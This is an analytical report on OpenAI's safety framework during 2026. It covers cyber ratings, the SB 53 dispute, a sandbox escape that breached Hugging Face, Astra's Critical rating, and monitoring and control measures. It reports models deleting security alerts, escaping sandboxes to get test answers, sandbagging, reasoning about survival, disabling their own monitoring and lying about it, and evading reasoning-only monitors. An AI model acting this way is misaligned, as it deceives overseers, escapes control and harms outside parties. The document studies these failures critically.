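OpenAI's later plans require safety staff to be close to training and somebody to assess the overall risk. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that it should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Ideally this would be a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to make one as rigorous for AI. The people writing such a document during training need to be close to the training. But a safety case is an argument about the overall risk, so somebody also has to combine the three separate arguments about biology, hacking and self-improvement. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north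 star", so they were still a goal in September.

Some of the independence may come from outside OpenAI. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, says that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, resolving disputes and publishing the results. Unlike OpenAI's own staff, these assessors don't need Chen's approval to advance in their careers, although they do need the company's permission to be there. They can't replace a Head of Preparedness, because they have no authority over the people who would have to fix the problems they find.

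### Records that would settle it

OpenAI could resolve most of the dispute without revealing anything useful to a competitor or an attacker. An organisation chart from the start of July and another from the start of August would show whether the specialists moved to different managers. Staff numbers for both dates would help too, especially if OpenAI said how many of those people worked on preparedness full time. If 30 people did so in July and 30 did in August, all under Jain, the denial would be basically accurate. If the August figure were 30 people who each spent a day a week on it, the Financial Times would have the better description. (Both figures are invented, as OpenAI has published neither.)

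OpenAI would reveal even more by saying who is responsible for each Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report, who checks for problems that span the categories, and whether that person can delay a report if the evidence is weak. It could also name the current chair of the Safety Advisory Group.

A new job listing for a Head of Preparedness would suggest that OpenAI still wanted one person in charge. If the company instead removed the title from the *Frontier Governance Framework*, that would suggest it had abolished the post.

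## Did OpenAI follow its own rules with GPT-5.3-Codex?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, two days after Altman announced Scandinaro's appointment. The model writes and runs code with little supervision, and it was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. By 10 February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of skipping a safeguard that the Preparedness Framework required, and thereby breaking a California law that had been in force for only a few weeks.

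The launch came so soon after the appointment that it provides almost no evidence about Scandinaro's work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes the cybersecurity safeguards as the product of a months-long effort, and testers had started attacking them in December 2025. No public source connects Scandinaro with the decisions that the Midas Project criticised.

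### Why OpenAI treated the model as High

OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each one took three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and performing consistently. It used a separate test for each skill.

GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well on professional hacking puzzles as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had not rated High. On CVE-Bench, the test of consistency, a model has to break into real web applications without a description of their weaknesses. The new model scored 90% and the old one 87%. The new model improved much more on the Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. It completed 12 of the 15 scenarios, while GPT-5.2-Codex completed eight. A scenario counted as completed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded, so the new model's 80% score is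 not the success rate of its individual attempts.

In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex noticed that a server was running a modified program, found a copy, worked out how it functioned and used a flaw in it to take over the server. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed. In another scenario, the model set off so many alarms that it was locked out of the exercise. It then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the security monitoring system, deleted the alerts and finished the task. OpenAI had not intended that route and closed it. The model kept trying similar tricks but failed.

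On the day of the release, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". But OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, and was treating it as High as a precaution because it could not rule out the possibility. Passing all three tests was necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because the practice networks had less clutter than real ones and did not represent a well-defended target.

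Irregular, an outside security company, also tested the model. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, up from 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but did slightly worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It completed none of the long scenarios that required it to plan an attack in stages and recover when something went wrong. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes High as "a conservative deployment posture". That seems right, and OpenAI deserves some credit for adopting it without waiting for proof.

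### Safeguards against misuse

OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests and added a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower AI model judged whether they were dangerous. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains to users that the company could then send risky requests to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking. OpenAI could also ban accounts, and it asked people who often did high-risk security work to prove their identity. Other logged-in users could use the model's advanced abilities by default, subject to monitoring.

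These protections had large gaps. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor caught 89% of the dangerous responses, but about three of every four responses it flagged were false alarms. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past the monitor on many different requests, and found six complete ones. The UK's AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. That jailbreak worked on 78% of the harmful requests in a set OpenAI supplied, with up to 200 tries per request.

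OpenAI launched anyway, arguing that such methods were hard to discover and that it could still detect and ban the people who used them. It did follow its procedure for misuse. Staff wrote a Safeguards Report, and the Safety Advisory Group found the protections sufficient, though critics may reasonably doubt that they were. The Midas Project's charge was about a different danger, that the model itself might act against OpenAI while the company's staff were using it.

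### SB 53 and the Midas Project's allegation

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers the developers of the largest AI models, identified partly by the computing power used to train them. Each company must publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, and may not make misleading statements about whether it has followed it. Companies must also report serious safety incidents, and the law strengthens protections for whistleblowers, according to *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, a summary by lawyers at Skadden (Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, 2025).

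Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because the duty was "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

The attorney general enforces the law, and penalties could run into millions of dollars, depending on how serious a violation is and how long it lasts. Fines of that size would hardly hurt OpenAI financially. A $10 million fine would equal a little over two hours of its revenue, at the annualised rate of about $40 billion that CTech reported in August. An official finding that OpenAI had broken its own safety policy would probably hurt it more.

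*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement has to start with press reports, whistleblowers or the attorney general's own suspicions. Much of the evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex was in OpenAI's system card, so the disclosure requirement worked better in this case than ARI might have expected.

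The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have deployed a High model without the required safeguards against misalignment. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes a public allegation and mentions no formal filing with the state. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It said the Framework's wording was ambiguous, the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, and GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. The Safety Advisory Group was among those who made that judgement.

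Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had also criticised Altman's announcement of the appointment, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

### Two readings of one rule

The disputed rule is the one in the Framework's cybersecurity row that requires protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use. In the column for risks, OpenAI explains that a model able to get past sandboxes or monitoring could compromise the company's control of every other risk, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. (A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep a running model away from other systems.)

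The rule covers internal use, so the public launch alone could not break it. To break it, OpenAI would have had to be using the model internally on a large scale, and the Framework does not define what counts as large. But the company wrote in the system card that its monitoring covered "all internal Codex usage" with standard tools, and it does not seem to have argued in its defense that this use was small.

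If the requirement stands alone, OpenAI probably broke the Framework. It had decided to treat the model as High, so it needed the safeguards in place before its staff used the model widely. OpenAI had begun monitoring internal use about five months earlier, but the monitoring did not check actions in time to stop them. The company conceded that the monitoring therefore fell short of what "would be adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal risks.

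If the reference to autonomy limits the requirement, as OpenAI reads it, GPT-5.3-Codex needed extra safeguards only if it was capable of long-range autonomy. OpenAI would then have broken its rule if it was wrong to conclude that the model lacked this capability.

There is a sensible argument for OpenAI's reading. The risk column contains two dangers, criminals using the model and the model escaping control, and each seems to correspond to its own safeguard. If a model can't escape control without long-range autonomy, a model without that autonomy doesn't need the safeguard against escape. OpenAI also didn't invent the ambiguity in response to the accusation, because Stein-Perlman had pointed it out in April 2025. But OpenAI therefore had ten months to fix a problem that an outside reader found at once, and in the system card it said it had "recently realized" that the wording was unclear.

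The rest of the Framework supports the Midas Project's reading. A separate entry on long-range autonomy suggests requiring a misalignment safeguards report if a model with that capability is rated High in any Tracked Category. If the cybersecurity rule also applied only to autonomous models, it would add little to that entry. OpenAI could answer that the entry describes only a "potential" response, while the cybersecurity rule is firm. But the simplest explanation for a special cybersecurity rule is that OpenAI wanted it to apply to every model rated High in cybersecurity.

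An appendix to the Framework offers a possible compromise, since one claim OpenAI may use to show that it is safe from a misaligned model is that the model can't act autonomously. So even if the rule covers every High cybersecurity model, OpenAI could have met it by proving that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. The main disagreement is then whether OpenAI must show that the model is not autonomous, as the Midas Project reads the rule, or has no duty until somebody finds that it is, as OpenAI reads it.

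OpenAI would have struggled to prove that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The appendix calls for tests showing that the model "cannot act autonomously" over long ranges, but OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy. It relied instead on its experts' judgement and on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which measures performance on computer tasks.

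The other evidence was mixed. Irregular found that the model lost track of its plan in long attacks, which supports OpenAI's position. But OpenAI itself wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still producing new findings after tens of hours. The Midas Project noted that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

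OpenAI was also more cautious about cybersecurity than about autonomy, although its definitions of the two risks overlap a good deal. A model with long-range autonomy could carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, and one way to reach High in cybersecurity is to automate whole attacks. The definitions aren't identical, since autonomy includes deceiving people where an attack requires it. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model could automate whole attacks, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because nobody had demonstrated that ability. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, the model would have needed the extra safeguards on either reading.

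Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, warned that GPT-5.3-Codex's improvement at sabotage might weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do. OpenAI's defence was largely an argument of that kind, although it also said its monitoring suggested that the model was unlikely to be misaligned. When instructed to sabotage another AI model, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. The sabotage tasks were short, and Apollo did not test whether the model could escape detection in a real company. Apollo rarely saw it deceive anyone unprompted, but it sometimes deliberately underperformed on science questions, and in some cases its written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

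On balance, the Midas Project has the better reading of the Framework, and OpenAI more likely than not failed to do what it required. It is less clear that OpenAI broke the law. The allegation depends on the Preparedness Framework being the document that SB 53 obliged the company to follow in February, which OpenAI did not contest in its published reply. A court would also have to decide how much freedom a company has to interpret an unclear promise it wrote.

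### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. The document is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the safety framework it maintains under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sets out how OpenAI reports on its models, secures them and responds to incidents.

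The document ranks cyber risk in three tiers. The second and third largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds, but neither lists required safeguards. OpenAI promises only "appropriate" mitigations and says it won't deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It also describes treating models as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule out that they have. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability but not for its autonomy.

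None of this resolves the ambiguity, because the new document omits the rule about large-scale internal use. It covers models inside the company "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight, but doesn't identify those cases. It also has three tiers for loss of control. A model at the second tier can do sustained expert work and reliably evade detection, but OpenAI calls most of the tiers exploratory. An outsider would learn less from this document than from the old table about whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed misalignment safeguards.

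The change may also have reduced the rule's legal force. In February, the Midas Project could argue that breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework broke the law. Since May, the framework OpenAI designates for SB 53 has left out the promise. OpenAI would still face trouble if it misled the public about its compliance, but simply failing to follow the older rule would be harder to punish.

OpenAI said in the system card that it would make its intended meaning explicit in a later version of the Preparedness Framework, and by August it was revising the framework. If OpenAI only adds its own reading to the text, the rule will be clear but weaker than most readers would have understood it to be in 2025.

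### California's response

The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A week later the attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His office was then looking into sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot, Grok. The office does not appear to have announced any case over the GPT-5.3-Codex launch.

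The state moved against OpenAI only after the Hugging Face breach in July. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the breach had not triggered any disclosure rule, so SB 53 was little help at first. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53 before it passed, asked California to extend the law to models still in training. The request amounted to an admission that the law had not covered a serious incident.

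Bonta's office opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The state sued on 16 November. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attorney general's office alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. The title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

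A court still has to test those claims, and they concern experimental models that OpenAI was running months after it released GPT-5.3-Codex, so they can't show that the February launch was unsafe. But the disputed rule addresses the danger involved in the breach, that a model with strong hacking skills could escape a sandbox while OpenAI was using it internally. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. In February, OpenAI had acknowledged that its internal monitoring could not prevent harm and argued that its rules did not yet require anything better.

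## Did the safeguards keep pace with the models?

In February Altman called for "commensurate safeguards" for the powerful models he expected, and those models came within months. In July two of them escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers, and in September OpenAI released Astra, the first model it had rated Critical in any category. The safeguards became much stronger over that period, but OpenAI added many of them only after the breach showed what was missing.

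This record is little evidence of how well Scandinaro did his job. The disputed break-up of the Preparedness team, which Constantin covered, came at the end of July, so he was apparently still in the post when the breach happened and had left by the time OpenAI assessed Astra. No public source connects him with the decisions behind either event.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had set out to measure how well its models could hack. Its testers reduced the models' safeguards so that the results would show their full ability, and ran them in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. The models got around those controls. In OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October, the company acknowledged that they had compromised parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.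 They wanted the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*

One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released. The other, a more capable research model used only internally, did most of the damage, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. OpenAI at first treated the breach mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". This diagnosis is more worrying because a model that cheats when a task is too hard may look for another flaw after OpenAI repairs the one in the sandbox.

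Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI saw models escaping their sandbox in late May and let the evaluation continue. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, also found that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them in the weeks before the breach.

OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Predicting what a model can do is the most basic task of preparedness, so this was more than a technical slip. OpenAI believes, from tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. If so, the company already had adequate safeguards but had left them off where it was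 running a model more capable than any it sold.

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, along with a post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that links to a separate investigation by METR. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the company's action plan contained some sensible steps but little reflection. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he complained that OpenAI's report, unlike METR's, quoted essentially none of the models' reasoning. He also thought OpenAI was wrong to see the problem as "mostly prosaic".

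### Had a model already reached Critical?

Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, several outside experts told Nolan that the models seemed to have passed the Critical threshold, at which the Framework requires a halt. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the research model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. He asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have Critical-level safeguards before going further. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project pointed out that the models had worked independently over a weekend, trying different approaches and combining several zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's makers don't know about. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI had to explain much better "how this threshold works".

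Johnston also saw that OpenAI could disagree, because a model can reach Critical by finding zero-day exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the breach had involved the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system. But a model can also reach Critical by planning a new kind of attack from a general goal, a criterion that doesn't mention severity. The breach looks closer to this second route, though OpenAI could still have argued that the target was not hardened enough or the strategy not new.

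OpenAI made neither argument. Its spokesperson did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating, but called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. Two weeks later, the company said it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. It gave no rating for the research model in that statement, although the Framework can cover agents that only OpenAI staff use. If the research model was Critical, the rule on halting development applied weeks before anyone outside the company had heard of Astra's results.

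Johnston had another complaint, which went back to the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex. In February OpenAI had defended itself by saying that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but the models in the breach reportedly worked alone for days. Even on OpenAI's reading of its rule, they probably needed safeguards against misalignment, unless the company did not count the testing as large-scale internal use. By September OpenAI was not using that defence for Astra. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the model's "ability to act autonomously" among the reasons the Framework requires safeguards for internal use.

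### The pauses of July and August

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models on research computers wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It restored a more limited way to execute code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed each remaining job. It also paused some frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems.

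On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, encrypted and restricted access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, as the Framework required, although the Framework uses the word "halt".

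OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra or cybersecurity, while smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead. OpenAI wrote that the work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had already determined Astra was Critical, but in its own post that day the company wrote only that the model "may" be.

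In *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, Harrison Dupré (2026) described the halt as indefinite and quoted Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, as saying that OpenAI was "very far from everything running back to normal". OpenAI restarted the large training run eight days after the article appeared.

The new monitoring was the most expensive of the changes for which OpenAI gave a cost. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm,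 they should pause the work. A model could therefore keep working for an hour after the system finds a concern, even if everyone meets these targets.

OpenAI estimated that the monitoring would use roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it because OpenAI does not monitor everything it does. If the monitored work took up a quarter of OpenAI's computing power (an invented figure), the monitoring would add 5% to the total. That would still be a substantial amount for a company whose researchers compete for computing time, and using it for monitoring is better evidence of commitment than a promise.

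### How OpenAI reached the Critical rating

On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Some of OpenAI's automated tests had become too easy to be informative. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. But Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one that it recalled.

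OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August, after Astra's training data ended. Astra took over the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and found and used two previously unknown flaws.

The company's experts then gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack in a laboratory. They could supervise it for safety but could not offer ideas or steer its research. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It developed a working attack on the operating system in less than 12 hours.

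These results strongly support a strict rating, but they do not cover everything in the definition of Critical, which refers to "many" hardened systems. In outside testing by Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could probably have used that finding to argue for High, but it chose the stricter rating, as it had with GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

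One of the less prominent tests is directly relevant to whether OpenAI could contain the model. The company set 22 challenges using software like that in its internal systems, including programs that control what a sandbox can send to the internet. Astra broke through in ten and GPT-5.6 Sol in one. OpenAI wrote that its security does not depend on this software alone, because it has further barriers behind it. The test suggests that OpenAI would need this kind of redundancy, which David Robinson would ask for in October.

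Astra did not reach Critical in any other category. OpenAI rated it High for biology and chemistry and below High for AI self-improvement.

### What protected Astra at release

OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient in the same post that announced the Critical rating, and said it would release the model soon. It declined to give a date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and released the model two days later, on 3 September. The Safety Advisory Group had made a recommendation based on an internal Safeguards Report, and OpenAI's leadership made the final decision, as the Framework sets out.

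Most customers received a restricted version of Astra. OpenAI gave access to the strongest hacking abilities first to a small group of testers, and later to defenders it had approved for a programme called Daybreak Blue. When asked to show that a software flaw could be exploited, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks under the ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access.

OpenAI also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks. It refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to extract help with hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI had built the prompts to defeat earlier models, though half came from an attacking system that it had not used in Astra's training. Four outside organisations looked for jailbreaks and found none serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. In February, testers had found six complete jailbreaks for GPT-5.3-Codex. The methods differed,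 but protection against misuse seems to have improved faster than one might have expected.

The protections against Astra itself are harder to judge. OpenAI gave the model some of the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach and planted decoy systems that it could attack instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to explain how this test related to Astra's training and to the breach. It added that observing no failures does not prove a model is reliable in other settings, partly because models can recognise tests.

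Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI told it to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". There is no evidence that Astra tried to do this during OpenAI's assessment, but its ratings in biology and self-improvement rest partly on tests it could have failed on purpose.

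The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, including much more control over what it writes in its reasoning. The institute had limited time, could not finish testing the model as an agent, and did not check whether Astra could actually evade a monitor. OpenAI's own results were more reassuring when the monitor could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning. That monitor caught every attack on the decoys, including those where OpenAI had told Astra to hide.

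OpenAI extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to customers' use of Astra. The monitoring system can pause or end a task automatically, but it runs alongside the model and does not approve each step in advance, so OpenAI acknowledged that harm could occur before the system intervenes. For some requests through the company's developer interface, the system can raise an alert but cannot stop the task.

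### Did OpenAI halt development?

Version 2 of the Framework commits OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to revise the Framework before then but did not commit to doing so.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or held back | What continued or restarted |
|---|---|---|
| After the July breach | Research runs with code execution or internet-connected tools; some frontier training, for two weeks | Code execution under tighter limits; later, smaller-scale training |
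| 7 August | Work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements | Work with Astra that did |
| 18 August | The largest planned training run; many Astra and cybersecurity jobs | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| 28 August | Some small experimental runs | The large training run |
| 3 September | Astra's strongest hacking abilities, for most users | Astra's general release |

OpenAI does not describe stopping all work on Astra at any point. Whether it had to depends on when the rule took effect. If the rule applied from 7 August, when the company could no longer rule out Critical capability, OpenAI should have stopped all development until the standards existed. It did not have to stop if the rule applied only from the formal rating on 1 September, because it had already set the standards by then.

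The later date fits the wording of the rule, which refers to models that have reached the threshold. But OpenAI's practice supports the earlier date, because in February it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High when it could not rule that level out. The Framework also calls for additional safeguards on models that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical. It would be odd for a company to act without proof at High but wait for proof at Critical, the more dangerous level.

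OpenAI hasn't said when it specified a Critical standard. On 7 August it listed the kinds of control it was putting in place. On 18 August it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the preceding weeks, and by 28 August it believed it had met the requirements for its large training run. So it was probably still writing parts of the standard in August while some work on Astra continued, which broke the rule on the stricter reading.

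The rule is also weaker than it sounds because it lets development resume once OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards. The Framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, but OpenAI also judges whether they do. The company does not appear to have published a general Critical standard that outsiders could apply to its next model, so they have only its account of what it did for Astra.

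There is a good case that the rules worked. OpenAI found the danger in its own tests, announced it the next day and held back expensive research, even though it was preparing for a share listing and had commercial reasons to keep quiet. Without a written threshold, nobody would have had an obvious point at which to stop, and Calvin would have had no text to quote when he demanded an answer. OpenAI also remained cautious after Astra's release, shelving a newer Astra model around the start of October after it failed safety tests.

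A less charitable reading is that OpenAI adapted the rules so that it could release the model. The Framework probably had little to do with the most dramatic step, the two-week pause in training. *Path to Astra* presents the pause as a response to the breach, although Fortune quotes the company as saying that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". From 7 August, OpenAI halted only the work that failed requirements that OpenAI itself was setting. It released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model, and the people who wanted to sell the model also decided whether its safeguards were good enough.

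The word "adapted" is slightly unfair, since the Framework always allowed OpenAI to release a Critical model with sufficient safeguards and left the company to work out what those were. But OpenAI had almost 16 months to work them out between publishing version 2 and the alarm over Astra, and it seems to have left much of that work until it had the model. The threshold made OpenAI slow down for some weeks, but it did not require anyone outside the company to agree that the danger was under control before development resumed.

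### The Framework that OpenAI has not yet revised

The forecast in version 2 was wrong. After finding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It wanted the new version to cover training as well as deployment, and to take more account of the settings in which models operate. OpenAI then rated and released Astra under the 2025 text.

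As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework. On 28 September it wrote that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", referring to its guidelines for safety during training, but did not say whether this would be part of the Preparedness Framework or a separate document. The *Frontier Governance Framework* from May is not the promised revision, since OpenAI wrote in it that it would keep developing the Preparedness Framework.

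This matters more for the next Critical model than it did for Astra. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a training run for future versions of Astra, apparently the same run that it later told reporters would produce a significantly more powerful model. OpenAI therefore began building Astra's successor before updating the rules that no longer fit Astra. Until it updates them, its requirements for a Critical model have to be pieced together from blog posts and a system card, which the company can depart from next time without formally changing a policy.

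### Incidents and new controls in the autumn

OpenAI kept finding cases of misbehaviour after Astra's release. By 16 October it had published 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The cases mostly show how poor OpenAI's oversight was before the breach. A rising count can also mean a company is looking harder, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing them.

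OpenAI disclosed two cases on 20 October that are more troubling because they were recent. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Before releasing Astra, it had tested for something similar by having an automatic reviewer reject an action and watching whether the model tried to get around the decision, which Astra never did. The test may have been too narrow, because an agent that misreads its instructions as permission can weaken the monitoring without trying to get around a decision.

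In November OpenAI described a fuller set of controls. Its *Safety* news page has an entry dated 9 November for Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised hacking model, had launched four days earlier. On 18 November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

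The automatic stop addresses one of Robinson's complaints, that in an earlier case the monitoring alerted staff but failed to shut the model down. The 35-second shutdown time is also a great improvement on the targets OpenAI described in August, but it is counted from when somebody gives the order. A person or a monitor must first notice that something is wrong, which took days at Hugging Face.
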